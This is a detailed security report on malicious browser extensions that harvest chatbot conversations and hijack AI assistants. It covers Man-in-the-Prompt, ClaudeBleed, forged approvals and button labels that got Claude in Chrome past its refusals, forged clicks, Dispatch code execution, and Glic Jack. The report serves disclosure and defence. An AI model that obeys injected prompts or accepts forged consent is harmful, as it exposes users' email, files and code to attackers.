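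The publisher had disclosed part of this. Its privacy policy of 25 June 2025 covered collecting prompts and answers, including for marketing analytics, and sharing raw browsing data with BIScience, a data broker. According to The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025), BIScience owns the publisher. New users saw a consent screen that mentioned "ChatAI communication" and presented the processing as protection. According to Koi, people who had installed the extension before July never saw this screen. In the Chrome store, the publisher declared that it did not sell users' data to third parties outside "approved use cases". "Theft" seems a fair word for what happened to the earlier users. It is more debatable for those who accepted the new screen, although few of them can have understood what they were accepting.

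Koi found the same code in 1ClickVPN Proxy, Urban Browser Guard and Urban Ad Blocker, three other products from this publisher. The four products together had just over eight million installations in the two stores. Seven of their eight store listings carried a "Featured" badge, which Google says it grants only after its staff have reviewed an extension. All four products were gone from Chrome's store by 18 December and from Edge's by 23 December. Idan Dardikman of Koi could not tell whether Google or the publisher had withdrawn the Chrome versions, but Google had removed their badges the day before.

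### The AITOPIA impersonators

Urban VPN began as a VPN, but in late December 2025, OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* described two extensions that imitated a real product to steal from its users. AITOPIA, a legitimate company, offers a sidebar for chatting with language models on any website. The two extensions copied the sidebar and added code to collect conversations. The larger one, "Chat GPT for Chrome with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet & DeepSeek AI", had more than 600,000 users and a Featured badge. The other, "AI Sidebar with Deepseek, ChatGPT, Claude and more", had more than 300,000 users.

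Their method was simpler than Urban VPN's and used only the DOM. After requesting consent to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data", the extension checked whether the current page's address contained "chatgpt" or "deepseek". If so, it located the conversation on the page and saved the messages on the user's computer. Every 30 minutes it sent them to the operators, together with the addresses of all open tabs. Those addresses could reveal search terms, the names of internal company sites and sometimes the tokens that keep a user logged in.

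OX Security reported both extensions to Google on 29 December, and they were still available the next day. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) wrote on 27 January that they had been removed.

In March 2026 Microsoft reported that its Defender security software had detected the extensions' activity at more than 20,000 organisations. Users could at first refuse the data collection, but later updates turned it back on. Microsoft also saw agentic browsers, whose assistants act for the user, download the extensions without explicit approval. It attributes this to the extensions' convincing names and descriptions but does not say how many cases it saw.

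The 900,000 figure is for installations, so the number of people may be lower. OX Security found that when a user uninstalled one of the two extensions, it opened the other in a new tab to encourage them to install that instead.

### AiFrame

The AiFrame campaign collected more from web pages and emails than from conversations on chatbot sites. Zargarov, a researcher at LayerX, traced 30 Chrome extensions with more than 260,000 users to a single operation, although her published list contains 32 extension identifiers. The extensions had names such as "AI Assistant" and "Gemini AI Sidebar", and several carried the Featured badge. The five most popular account for about 86% of the installations.

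The supposed assistant was a web page loaded from the operators' server. The extension displayed it in a full-screen frame over the current page. The frame looked like the extension's own interface, but anything the user typed there went into the operators' page. When the frame sent a command, a content script extracted the title and text of the page the user was viewing, even if it was behind a login, and sent them to the server. The frame could also start the browser's speech recognition and receive the transcript, although browser permissions might prevent this.

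Fifteen of the extensions had a separate script for Gmail that read the visible text of email threads and sometimes of drafts. When the user requested an AI summary or reply, the extension sent this text to the operators.

A legitimate AI email helper may also have to send the email to a server. AiFrame is suspicious because the same code appeared under dozens of names, many borrowed from well-known AI products, with a website that seemed to exist mainly as cover. Zargarov presents evidence of what the code can send but doesn't estimate how much the operators collected.

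One of the extensions disappeared from Chrome's store on 6 February 2025, and an identical copy appeared under a new name less than two weeks later. Zargarov reports no other removals.

### Man-in-the-Prompt

A content script that can copy a conversation can usually add to it too. LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* described this in July 2025 under the name Man-in-the-Prompt. The prompt box on a chatbot's website is an ordinary part of the DOM, so an extension with a script on the page can fill in the box, submit the text and read the answer. The chatbot's server receives the question in the user's logged-in session, as if the user had typed it. As with ShadowPrompt, the injected text doesn't arrive in an outside document that the model could treat as untrusted.

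For its ChatGPT demonstration, LayerX built an extension that received commands from a server. When the server sent a question, the extension opened ChatGPT in a background tab, submitted the question and copied the answer to an outside log. It then deleted the chat, so the exchange would not have appeared in the user's history.

LayerX does not say what information it obtained this way. An attacker could ask their own chatbot ordinary questions, so a user's account is worth hijacking only if it gives the model access to something private, such as earlier conversations, uploaded files or connected services.

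The Gemini demonstration shows more clearly what an attacker could gain. Google offers business customers a Gemini side panel inside Gmail, Docs and other Workspace applications. Unlike Gemini in Chrome, this panel is part of the web page's DOM. LayerX found that an extension could write to the panel's prompt box even when the panel was closed or the extension had hidden it. In the demonstration, the extension used the closed panel to retrieve confidential files and send them out.

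Gemini can search everything the user has access to in Workspace, including files that colleagues have shared. An extension with a script on the Gmail page could already read the emails displayed there. By using Gemini as a confused deputy, it can also reach documents stored at a different origin, where it may have no access of its own. The attacker can request a list of customers or a summary of recent calls without knowing where the information is kept.

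### What LayerX tested and what it inferred

LayerX says it tested the technique on all the leading commercial chatbots. Akamai, which has since bought LayerX, published a later copy of LayerX's post, credited to Gispan. That copy lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek as vulnerable. LayerX published demonstrations only for ChatGPT and Gemini.

LayerX's post claims that "every" AI application is affected and that the most exposed are the internal chatbots companies run on their own confidential data. The mechanism makes this likely wherever the prompt box is in a web page, but LayerX describes no test on a company's internal system, and its example of an extension extracting unreleased product plans is hypothetical.

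LayerX also says that its ChatGPT extension needed no permissions, so tools that score extensions by their permissions could not detect it. But the extension still needed access to ChatGPT's site, which a scoring tool could take into account. LayerX sells a product that monitors extensions' behaviour, so it has an interest in claiming that permission checks are useless.

LayerX reported the Gemini finding to Google, which replied that it was not a software vulnerability. According to SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data*, LayerX agrees that the finding does not call for a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, and describes it as a general weakness. Google has a point, because the browser is working as designed when it lets an extension change a page the user has given it access to. Legitimate products such as Prompt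 Archer and PromptFolder depend on this access to store prompts and insert them into chatbots, so a ban on writing to the prompt box would break them too. But Google's answer doesn't help a user whose company files an extension has searched through Gemini.

### Has anyone used this outside a demonstration?

The extensions in these campaigns copied text, according to Koi, OX Security, Microsoft and Zargarov. None of these sources describes an extension that typed instructions into a victim's chatbot. *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* (Loupia, 2026) covers another demonstration, a September 2026 test in which an ordinary extension steered five browser assistants.

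Copying conversations has practical advantages for an attacker over inserting questions. Copied conversations can be sold, as Urban VPN's arrangement with BIScience shows. The same code collects them from millions of people, and the attacker doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for. An inserted question can fail if the model refuses, and it may leave behind a chat that the user notices.

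Still, the lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Koi searched for extensions that could read conversations and send them away, so it was likely to find that kind. An extension built like LayerX's would delete its chats. And when the operators control an extension from a server, as with AiFrame, researchers see only what it does while they examine it.

The closest recorded case of instructions inserted in the wild involves links, which put text in the same box as Man-in-the-Prompt does but need no extension. In a February post, Microsoft (2026) describes web addresses that fill in an assistant's prompt box when the user clicks on them, for instance through a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog. The prepared prompt can include an instruction to remember a certain company as the best supplier, so that the assistant favours it in later conversations. Microsoft calls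 this AI Recommendation Poisoning and says it observed numerous real attempts, though in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviours reported earlier. The post opens with an invented example in which a finance director commits millions to a supplier after such a click.

### How likely a user is to have a hostile extension

Suppose that every extension has the same chance p of being hostile, independently of all others. One extension is then harmless with probability 1 − p, and n extensions are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that a user with n extensions has at least one hostile one is therefore

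1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 0.5% and n = 10, this is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 4.9%. The value of p is assumed for illustration, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Assumed p | 5 extensions | 10 extensions | 20 extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 18.3% | 33.2% |

We can't determine p from the known campaigns. Urban VPN, the AITOPIA impersonators and AiFrame account for 36 Chrome extensions, or 0.025% of the roughly 145,000 that LayerX counted in the store in 2025. That figure includes only three campaigns that researchers happened to catch. It also counts every extension equally, although one of the 36 had six million users and nearly nine in ten Chrome extensions have fewer than 1,000.

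The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Urban VPN's publisher had four products with the same hidden code, and the AITOPIA impersonators promoted each other. If hostile extensions tend to arrive together, they are concentrated among fewer people, and a user's chance of having at least one falls. In the extreme case where a user's ten extensions are either all hostile or all harmless, it falls to 0.5%. The chance can never exceed n times p, which is 5% here, so 4.9% is close to the maximum. An error in p matters far more. p must also differ between people, since someone who tries every free VPN takes more risk than someone with a single well-known password manager.

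The most detailed figures for n come from LayerX. Its 2025 report found that 99% of users at its client companies had at least one extension and 52% had more than ten. The 2026 report again gives 99% for at least one, but only "more than one-in-four" users had over ten, and about one in six at large companies. LayerX does not explain the drop, which could reflect a change in its clients or stricter company policies.

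These counts come from LayerX, which sells a product for controlling extensions, and both reports end with an advertisement for it. The counts cover only LayerX's customers, which may have had more extensions than most businesses or been more concerned about them. The product is a browser extension, so if LayerX counted it, nearly every customer's browser would have at least one extension for that reason alone.

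A company can estimate its own exposure by taking n as the number of different extensions across all its staff. With 200 extensions and the same assumed p, the formula gives 63%. Independence matters much more at this size, because n times p is now 100% and no longer sets a useful limit. The 63% also covers every kind of hostile extension, including those that only redirect shoppers, so the chance that one reads or writes in the company's chatbots is lower. How much lower depends on which sites each extension can access. Administrators can list and restrict that access.

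## How one extension gives orders to an assistant extension

An attacker who can start tasks in an assistant extension can do more than one who can only type into a chatbot's website, because the assistant can also act on the user's other sites. In 2026 two security firms, LayerX and Manifold Security, showed that another extension could start tasks in Claude in Chrome. Both used a connection that Anthropic had built to let its own website open the side panel and give new users a demonstration, so neither had to break the isolation between extensions.

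### Research from before AI assistants

Ten years earlier, *CrossFire* (Buyukkayhan, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2016) examined how Firefox extensions could use each other's functions. All extensions of the older type shared one script environment, so a malicious extension could call a function defined by a harmless one, for example to download a file, without containing suspicious code itself. Buyukkayhan and colleagues found functions they could misuse in nine of the ten most popular Firefox extensions. They also submitted a test extension that worked this way to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and its reviewers approved it.

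This method disguised the malicious extension but gave it no new power, because every Firefox extension of that type already had nearly the full powers of the browser. Mozilla ended the shared environment in 2017, when Firefox switched to a type of extension much like Chrome's.

Later studies measured what an attacker with few privileges can gain by sending messages to an extension with many. *EmPoWeb* (Somé, 2019) analysed 78,315 extensions for Chrome, Firefox and Opera and found 197 that would do things for a web page that the page could not do itself, such as fetching data from other sites or handing over cookies and browsing history. *DoubleX* (Fass, Somé and colleagues, 2021) used a program to trace incoming messages through an extension's code and see what they could reach. The program flagged 278 of 154,484 Chrome extensions, and the researchers showed that an attacker could exploit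 184 of them, in some cases to run code on any website.

These are 0.25% and 0.12% of the extensions examined. The true shares are probably higher, since programs of this kind miss some flaws. DoubleX, for example, found about 93% of the flaws in a test set of extensions already known to be vulnerable.

In most of the vulnerable extensions in these two studies, the developer had accidentally let an outside message reach a powerful function. An assistant extension has such a path by design, because it takes in text and acts on it across the user's accounts. The developer can't remove that path without removing the product, and can only control whose text enters it.

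### Why the address claude.ai was not enough

When Anthropic repaired ShadowPrompt in January 2026, it restricted messages that can start a task to those from the exact address https://claude.ai. On 27 April LayerX reported that another extension could still send such messages, and named the flaw ClaudeBleed. LayerX had tested version 1.0.69, which Anthropic had released five days earlier.

The attacking extension declares a content script for claude.ai that runs in the main world. The script sends Claude in Chrome the same type of message that the site uses for new users, but with a prompt chosen by the attacker. It addresses the message using Claude in Chrome's identifier, which is public. Chrome labels the message as coming from claude.ai. Because that address is on Claude in Chrome's list, Claude starts working on the prompt as if the user had written it.

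The January repair restricted which addresses could send such messages, but the address of a message from the main world does not show whose script sent it. ClaudeBleed would therefore have worked as long as the list of allowed addresses included even one website.

The attacking extension must be able to run a script on claude.ai, as The Hacker News points out. Many ordinary extensions can, because they have access to all websites. LayerX was too broad when it wrote that any extension could carry out the attack, even one without permissions, and the claim reached the headline of CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude's Chrome extension allowed 'any' other plugin to hijack*.

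### Approvals without an action, and labels that lied

Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as sending an email, but the attacker could answer through the same channel as the prompt. LayerX found that Claude eventually went ahead if the script kept sending a general statement of consent, even when Claude had asked for a specific answer.

Claude did not tie an approval to a particular action. When a bank asks a customer to confirm a payment, it shows the amount and the recipient, and the confirmation is valid only for that payment. An approval that doesn't specify an action can be used for any action, including one the user has never heard of. In *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, Borah (2026), who works for the AI security firm Akto, calls an approval that a program can give "a logging feature, not a control". Borah also mentions a test with no attacker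 in which the user approved a plan and the assistant then went to a site that was not in the plan.

Claude still blocked some actions after the forged consent, such as sharing an organisation's Google Drive file with someone outside the organisation. LayerX got past this kind of refusal by changing what Claude saw. Every view of a page that Zenity Labs lists for Claude in Chrome reflects the DOM, which a script on the page can alter. LayerX removed words that marked material as sensitive and gave the sharing button a harmless name. It then asked Claude to click the button by that name, and Claude shared the file.

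Claude's refusal depended on recognising the action, and its only evidence was the page. Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold, told CyberScoop that this was the most sophisticated part of the attack, and that it shows why companies cannot protect an assistant by monitoring its prompts alone. The prompt in this attack would have looked like a request to click a harmless button.

The label trick also requires more of the attacker than LayerX's summary suggests. The button was on Google Drive's page, and a script confined to claude.ai can't change anything there. The attacking extension would have needed access to Drive as well, or would have had to get Claude to change the label. With access to Drive, it might have been able to press the button itself.

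LayerX demonstrated four results:

- Claude took a file from a Google Drive folder and shared it with an outsider.
- Claude sent an email from the user's account on the attacker's instructions.
- Claude summarised the five latest emails in the inbox, sent the summary to an outside address, and deleted the sent message.
- Claude copied source code from a private repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store their work.

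The researchers gave these orders through a remote-control function in their test extension. The attacking script couldn't read Claude's replies, because they appear in the side panel, which is not part of the web page. LayerX instead repeated its requests and watched for effects, such as an email arriving. It does not report how many attempts the demonstrations took, so they show that the attack could succeed but not how reliably.

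### The partial repair in version 1.0.70

Anthropic answered within a day. It told LayerX that an earlier report already covered the issue and that a coming release would fix it by removing the part of the extension that receives these messages.

Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, left it in place but made Claude in Chrome ask for approval in the side panel before opening a site, interacting with a page or summarising one. This was a real obstacle because a script on claude.ai cannot reach the panel, so it could no longer consent for the user.

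LayerX found two ways around it. Claude in Chrome had a default mode called "Ask before acting" and another called "Act without asking", for users who did not want to approve every step. In "Act without asking" mode, the new approval requests did not appear and the original attack still worked. LayerX could also detect from outside whether that mode was on and time the attack accordingly.

People who turned off Claude's confirmation questions had agreed only that Claude could carry out their own requests without checking back, so they had not accepted the risk of a stranger making requests.

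The second way also worked against users who had chosen to be asked before Claude acted. Version 1.0.70 did not check how a side panel session had started, so LayerX could open a separate session that acted without asking. In a video made with this version, the test extension had Claude open a Drive file named "Top Secret" and share it with an outsider. Borah says researchers needed less than a day to bypass the fix.

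### Nine fixed tasks

In a more substantial change later that month, Anthropic stopped scripts on claude.ai from sending Claude their own prompts. They could only choose from nine tasks whose wording was stored inside the extension. According to The Hacker News, three were practice exercises for new users, three were for the delivery service DoorDash, the sales program Salesforce and the property site Zillow, and three were for Gmail, Google Docs and Google Calendar.

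Of the nine tasks, the Gmail one finds promotional messages and clicks their unsubscribe links, and the Salesforce one can modify sales leads, according to TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'*. The Google Docs task opens the user's latest document and its comments. Tom's Guide's *Claude : une faille permet à des pirates d'espionner vos données Gmail* adds that the Calendar task can create appointments.

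Even so, the change removed most of what had made ClaudeBleed dangerous. None of the published descriptions includes a task that would share a file with a stranger, email the attacker or copy source code, so an attacker could not repeat LayerX's demonstrations by choosing from this list. But the list only limits which tasks can be requested, and Manifold found that Anthropic still did not check who was requesting them.

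### A click that nobody made

Claude in Chrome has its own content script on claude.ai, which waits for the user to click a certain button. When the script detects a click, it reads a task number attached to the button. If the number belongs to one of the nine tasks, the side panel opens with that task's prompt loaded.

A script can also produce a click, as many harmless programs do. Browsers therefore mark each click to show whether the user or a script made it. The marker is reliable, but developers have to write code to check it, and Anthropic's script did not include that check. Another extension could therefore add the right kind of button to the page, attach the number of the Gmail task, and click it by script.

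Unlike ClaudeBleed, which needs the main world, this attack can run from an extension's ordinary isolated world because the button is in the shared DOM. Manifold's researchers demonstrated it by pasting six lines of code into the browser's developer console on claude.ai rather than running them from an extension. The log showed that Claude in Chrome had accepted a click marked as artificial. The flaw is in the code around the model, and it appeared whether the panel used Claude Opus, Sonnet or Fable.

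In "Ask before acting" mode, a request for approval appeared in the side panel, and Claude read nothing until the user agreed. Some users might agree, since the panel is genuine and the task looks like one of Claude's own suggestions. In "Act without asking" mode, the task ran immediately. On CVSS, a common ten-point scale for the severity of security flaws, Manifold rated this one 7.7 in the first mode and 9.6, or "critical", in the second.

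The higher score seems too high for what Manifold demonstrated. The attacker can choose one of nine tasks but can't change its wording or add a recipient. LayerX had found that a script on claude.ai can't read the side panel, so the forged click alone doesn't show the attacker the emails Claude has read. The most direct harm would come from tasks that change something, such as editing a sales lead.

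A forged click could do more when combined with hostile text. In Zenity's Gmail attack, an instruction hidden in the inbox had no effect until the user asked Claude about their email. An extension that can start the Gmail task could make that request itself while the user is away from the computer. Neither Manifold nor Zenity has shown this combination, and the fixed task might not open the hostile message. Still, a list of harmless tasks is safe only if the text those tasks read is also safe.

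Manifold proposed a one-line fix that would make Claude in Chrome ignore clicks made by scripts. This would stop another extension from starting Claude without a click from the user. It probably wouldn't be enough, because the attacking extension controls how the page looks. It could put the button under something the user wants to click, and the browser would correctly mark that click as genuine.

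### A setting in the panel's address

Manifold also found that Claude in Chrome can start without permission checks. Its side panel is a page with an address, and a setting in that address turns the checks off. The user doesn't have to approve this first. A red banner warns that Claude can now take most actions online, but it appears only once the session is running.

Nobody outside the extension could use this setting when Manifold reported it, because only the extension itself can build the address. Manifold was concerned that a later flaw might let a web page or another extension supply the address. The forged click could then start a task without approval, even for users who had chosen to be asked. This concern is reasonable, because LayerX had recently opened unapproved sessions in version 1.0.70 by a similar route.

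### Anthropic's replies

Manifold reported both findings on 21 May against version 1.0.72. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and then closed both reports. It said the ClaudeBleed report, which "remains open pending a complete fix", already tracked the problem behind the forged click. It classed the finding about the address as informative, because the extension uses the setting only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended.

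Both answers have some merit. Companies that pay for reports of flaws routinely close duplicates, and the forged click and ClaudeBleed have the same cause. A scheduled task also needs some way to run while the user is asleep, and Manifold agreed that it could not trigger the setting from outside. Anthropic had already limited outsiders to nine tasks, which The Hacker News calls "a real improvement".

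Anthropic's later handling of the problem is harder to defend. It marked its internal report as resolved before 9 June. On 7 July, Manifold compared version 1.0.80, released that day, with version 1.0.72, eight releases earlier, and found that the code for the click and for the panel's start was byte-for-byte identical.

The Hacker News downloaded version 1.0.80 of the extension from the Chrome Web Store and inspected all 90 of its script files. It found no check for artificial clicks, but did find the code that turns off permission checks when the address contains the setting. This independently confirms that the faulty code was in the product people were using. The outlet describes only a code inspection, so the evidence that the attack works still comes from Manifold's test.

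By 14 July Anthropic had not published an advisory or responded publicly to Manifold, and The Hacker News found no entry for either issue in the CVE catalogue. The outlet notes that outsiders can't tell what "resolved" meant. Anthropic may have been planning another fix, or may have decided that the remaining risk didn't justify one. It had also not responded when CyberScoop asked about ClaudeBleed in May.

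Some coverage overstated the danger. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) treated ClaudeBleed and Manifold's finding as one flaw, and said on 15 July that a rogue extension could make Claude send emails in a user's name or copy private GitHub code. That describes ClaudeBleed before the limit to nine tasks. The article's main advice, to turn off "Act without asking" and remove extensions that you do not fully trust, applies to both flaws.

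### The state of the repair

The table follows Claude in Chrome from the release that LayerX first tested.

| Date in 2026 | Version | What changed or what a test found |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | 1.0.69 | A script on claude.ai can send Claude any prompt and forge approvals (LayerX) |
| 6 May | 1.0.70 | Approval requests appear in the side panel, and LayerX gets around them |
| 21 May (date of Manifold's report) | 1.0.72 | Outside scripts can start only nine fixed tasks, but a forged click is enough |
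| 7 July | 1.0.80 | The code that accepts the click is unchanged (The Hacker News) |
| 16 July | 1.0.81 | Effect on the forged click unknown |

The last entry, Punto Informatico's *Claude per Chrome consente di eseguire azioni pericolose*, reported that the new version was in the store but could not confirm whether it fixed the flaw. Six weeks later, Anthropic took the extension out of beta and offered it on all paid plans, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026).

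On 4 September Borah wrote that both ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed "are closed". He names the version that fixed ShadowPrompt, but for ClaudeBleed he mentions only the partial fix in 1.0.70, which failed. He does not name a later version or describe a test, so his statement may be true but is weak evidence that Anthropic now checks who sends a request. Also in September, Forever Security, which sells protection for companies' computers, reported that it had taken control of Claude in Chrome in another way during its BragJack research on five browser assistants.

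The approval step may also have become a weaker obstacle to a forged click. In July the default was "Ask before acting", so most users would have seen an approval request. The panel now starts in "Automatically approve", so users may see no request if Claude classifies its built-in Gmail task as safe. Whether it would classify the task as safe when a script had started it still needs testing, because the July reports predate the new default.

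### Could a hostile extension do this damage anyway?

A hostile extension can harm a user whether or not they use Claude. Extensions have copied millions of people's conversations without any assistant's help. Gal Weizman, a researcher at Forever Security, whose company has an interest in stressing the danger, concedes that an extension that reads pages and acts through the user's logins is "already a serious compromise". Controlling the assistant may not let such an attacker do anything more, depending on which sites the extension can access.

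Suppose an extension can run scripts only on claude.ai. On its own, it can copy the user's conversations with Claude and type new prompts into the chat, and it may be able to use any services linked to the user's Claude account. The browser keeps it away from every other site. The table compares this with what the extension could do by giving orders to Claude in Chrome, for a user who has not linked any other services to Claude.

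| Target | Extension alone, on claude.ai only | Through Claude in Chrome 1.0.69 | Through Claude in Chrome 1.0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations on claude.ai | Read and write | Read and write | Read and write |
| Gmail | No access | Read, send and delete messages | Start one fixed task |
| Google Drive and Docs | No access | Open and share files | Start one fixed task |
| Private code on GitHub | No access | Copy | No task for it |
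| Salesforce | No access | Any request, though LayerX showed none | Start one fixed task |

With version 1.0.69, the user had agreed only to this extension's warning about a single website, but the attacker could read and send the user's email. LayerX says the flaw "effectively breaks Chrome's extension security model", which fairly describes its effect here, although Chrome's own mechanisms worked as designed. By version 1.0.80, the attacker could trigger only a handful of tasks and could not read their results directly.

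An extension with access to every site can do nearly all of this without Claude. It can read an email when the user opens it, press the "share" button in Drive, and copy code from a GitHub page, all using the user's own logins. According to Borah, Anthropic blocks Claude from financial sites altogether, but such an extension can read the user's bank statement.

Using Claude also has drawbacks for this attacker, since Claude may refuse the request or stop to ask the user, and its work shows in the side panel. An attacker who already has working code for Gmail would be better off using that.

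Claude can still save that attacker some work. Code that presses buttons in Gmail has to be written for Gmail and breaks when Google redesigns the page, while a request in plain English works on sites the attacker has never seen. Using Claude also helps hide the attack, much as borrowed functions did in Firefox ten years ago. Someone reviewing the hostile extension would find code that sends a message on claude.ai but nothing that touches email. TechRadar notes that browser activity and network connections on the user's computer can look normal while Claude carries out the attacker's task.

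So the objection mostly holds for extensions with access to everything, but it is mostly wrong about those with little access. How much ClaudeBleed added to the risk for users as a whole depends on how many extensions can reach claude.ai but not the user's email, such as tools that store prompts and insert them into chatbots. Neither LayerX nor Manifold counts these extensions. An attacker could also exploit a flaw in a legitimate extension of this kind, since running a script through it would give the attacker the same access to claude.ai.

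### When the assistant is connected to the computer

The objection also leaves out targets outside the browser. Some assistants can run programs on the user's computer, which a browser extension normally cannot do, however many websites it can access.

Weizman tested this with Dispatch, a feature that lets people send tasks from their phone to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's program for working with files and running commands on a computer. He found that Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary logged-in session on claude.ai, although the site displayed no link to it. An extension with a script on claude.ai could therefore send tasks to the desktop program. The attack did not involve Claude in Chrome, but the fault closely resembles ClaudeBleed because Anthropic again treated a session on its website as proof of what the user wanted.

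In the test, the script sent four prompts that asked Claude to install a software package. Claude hesitated because it did not know the package. Here the conversation took place on the web page, so the attacker could read Claude's answer, and another message in the user's name reassured it. The approval buttons were on the page too. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), the script clicked any "Allow" button once a second. Claude installed the package, which opened the computer's calculator, a common and harmless way to show that an attacker can run code.

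Weizman argues in *ThisBash Escape* that permission to interact with a website should not amount to permission to run commands on a computer. This answers the objection even for an extension with access to every site, because it could not have run those commands alone. But the attack worked only if the user was logged in to both claude.ai and Claude Desktop, Dispatch was switched on, and the computer was awake with the desktop program open. Forever Security reports no real attacks.

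Weizman also describes a version that crosses from one computer to another. If someone uses a personal Claude account both at home and on a work laptop, a hostile extension in the home browser could send commands to the laptop. He did not demonstrate this, as his test ran on a single machine. But Dispatch is designed to connect devices, and Forever Security has seen personal accounts set up this way on its customers' work computers.

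Anthropic received the report on 14 May, accepted it as valid five days later, and closed it as a duplicate of an issue it had already found. On 13 October it told the researchers that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. In early November, Weizman wrote that the attack still worked. Anthropic's help page at the time listed the feature as closed to new users but still available to some existing users for now. Weizman says that two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, allow the same attack, but he has not yet published a test of either.

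What an extension gains by hijacking an assistant therefore depends on what the company has connected to that assistant. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that an extension gains no special powers by changing Gemini's web app in an ordinary tab, but that the same app can read local files and use the camera when it runs in Chrome's assistant panel. In its September research, Forever Security could direct Claude in Chrome's actions in the browser but did not get access to local files, the camera or the microphone, according to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026).

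## How extensions reach assistants built into the browser

A company that makes both the browser and the assistant can, in principle, block extensions from the assistant completely. Anthropic cannot do this for Claude in Chrome, because Google decides what extensions may do there. Yet in 2025 Unit 42 found that an ordinary extension could reach the user's files and camera through a gap in Chrome's protection of its own assistant, Gemini. Weizman, who described that flaw publicly in March 2026, reported in September that related attacks had also worked on Comet, Edge, Opera's AI browser Neon and Claude in Chrome.

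### A website inside a privileged panel

Gemini's panel in Chrome is largely a website. When the user clicks the Gemini icon in the toolbar, Chrome opens the internal page chrome://glic. According to The Hacker News (2026), this page loads the web app from gemini.google.com in a WebView, a component that displays a website inside another program. People can open the same app in an ordinary tab.

Forever Security describes a built-in assistant as having a "brain" and a "body". The brain is the language model, which runs on the assistant developer's servers. The body is the part inside the browser that can see the screen, open files, use the camera and act on pages. A web app connects the two. If the user asks about a chart on the current page, the app sends the question to the model. If the model needs a screenshot, the app requests one from the browser, which supplies it because the request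 comes from a trusted address.

An ordinary website has no such access. It can read only the files the user selects, and it needs the user's permission to turn on the camera.

Loading the app from a website lets Google change it without releasing a new version of Chrome. But the code that commands the browser then arrives over the network from a site that extensions are allowed to alter. An extension that changes Gemini in a tab can interfere with the user's conversation and whatever the account is connected to. If it could make the same change in the panel, it could also command the browser. Chrome therefore has to stop extensions from running scripts in the panel, changing its DOM or intercepting its network traffic, even though they may do all of this to the same site in a tab.

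Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that AI browsers often lack this kind of separation. The security firm exploited this weakness in several browsers to spread false information and leak data from one site to another. It compares these attacks with two older kinds that web developers spent years building defences against, cross-site scripting (the kind of flaw behind ShadowPrompt) and cross-site request forgery (in which one site makes the browser send a request to another under the user's login).

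### Glic Jack

The flaw in Chrome, CVE-2026-0628, which its discoverers named Glic Jack, involved declarativeNetRequest, a permission that ad blockers commonly use. An extension with this permission gives the browser rules for handling network traffic, for example to block an address, redirect a request or change the headers that a server sends with a page. The browser applies the rules itself.

Unit 42 found that Chrome applied these rules to gemini.google.com even when the Gemini panel was loading it. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome, Edge* explains how the researchers used this:

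1. The extension weakened the protections of the Gemini app inside the panel.
2. It diverted one of the scripts that the app loads, so that the panel ran the attacker's code.
3. That code sent Chrome the commands that Gemini normally sends, and Chrome carried them out as if they came from the assistant.

Unit 42 showed in its report to Google that an ordinary extension could turn on the camera and microphone without asking the user, access files and folders on the computer, and take screenshots of any website that uses an encrypted connection, as nearly all now do. The user only had to click the Gemini button to open the panel.

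The extension could also fill the panel with a phishing page, such as a fake login form. Users have good reason to trust the panel more than a web page because it is part of the browser, which also normally makes it a good place for an approval step. But an extension that controlled the panel's contents could presumably also have altered an approval request or answered it.

According to Forever Security's summary of the results, the extension gained access to the browser functions that Chrome's AI agent uses by sending commands in the agent's place, but it did not gain control of the agent itself. Gemini's model played no part in the attack and received no hostile instructions, so even a perfect ability to recognise them would have made no difference.

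The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave Glic Jack a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. CISA set the score because the National Institute of Standards and Technology had not. According to SANS's summary, the catalogue entry attributes the flaw to "insufficient policy enforcement" in Chrome's WebView, so the fault was in the browser, which failed to apply a restriction it should have.

Google had said that LayerX's Man-in-the-Prompt was not a software vulnerability. The two answers are consistent because the Gemini panel in Gmail is part of a web page, while the one in Chrome is part of the browser.

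Unit 42 reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, soon after Google added Gemini to Chrome in September. Google reproduced the flaw and fixed it in Chrome 143.0.7499.192. Penligent, a security vendor, dates that release to 6 January 2026, 75 days after the report. Unit 42's parent company sells a browser it advertises as protection against such extensions, but Google's fix confirms the flaw was real.

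### BragJack

Weizman's September 2026 research, which he named BragJack, covers Glic Jack and four other attacks. All five start with a malicious extension that the user has already installed. According to The Hacker News, each attack needs two common permissions, declarativeNetRequest and one that lets the extension change web pages. With these, the extension inserts its own code into a page that the assistant trusts and sends the assistant messages that appear to come from the vendor.

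The results differ a good deal between products. The table combines Forever Security's results with the routes that press reports describe.

| Product | Route | What the extension gained | Bounty | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Network rules that Chrome applied to the panel | Local files, screenshots, camera and microphone | $7,000 | Chrome 143.0.7499.192, January 2026 |
| Comet | A Perplexity test site that the agent trusted | Control of the agent, local files, screenshots, browsing history | $7,000 | No CVE, repair unconfirmed |
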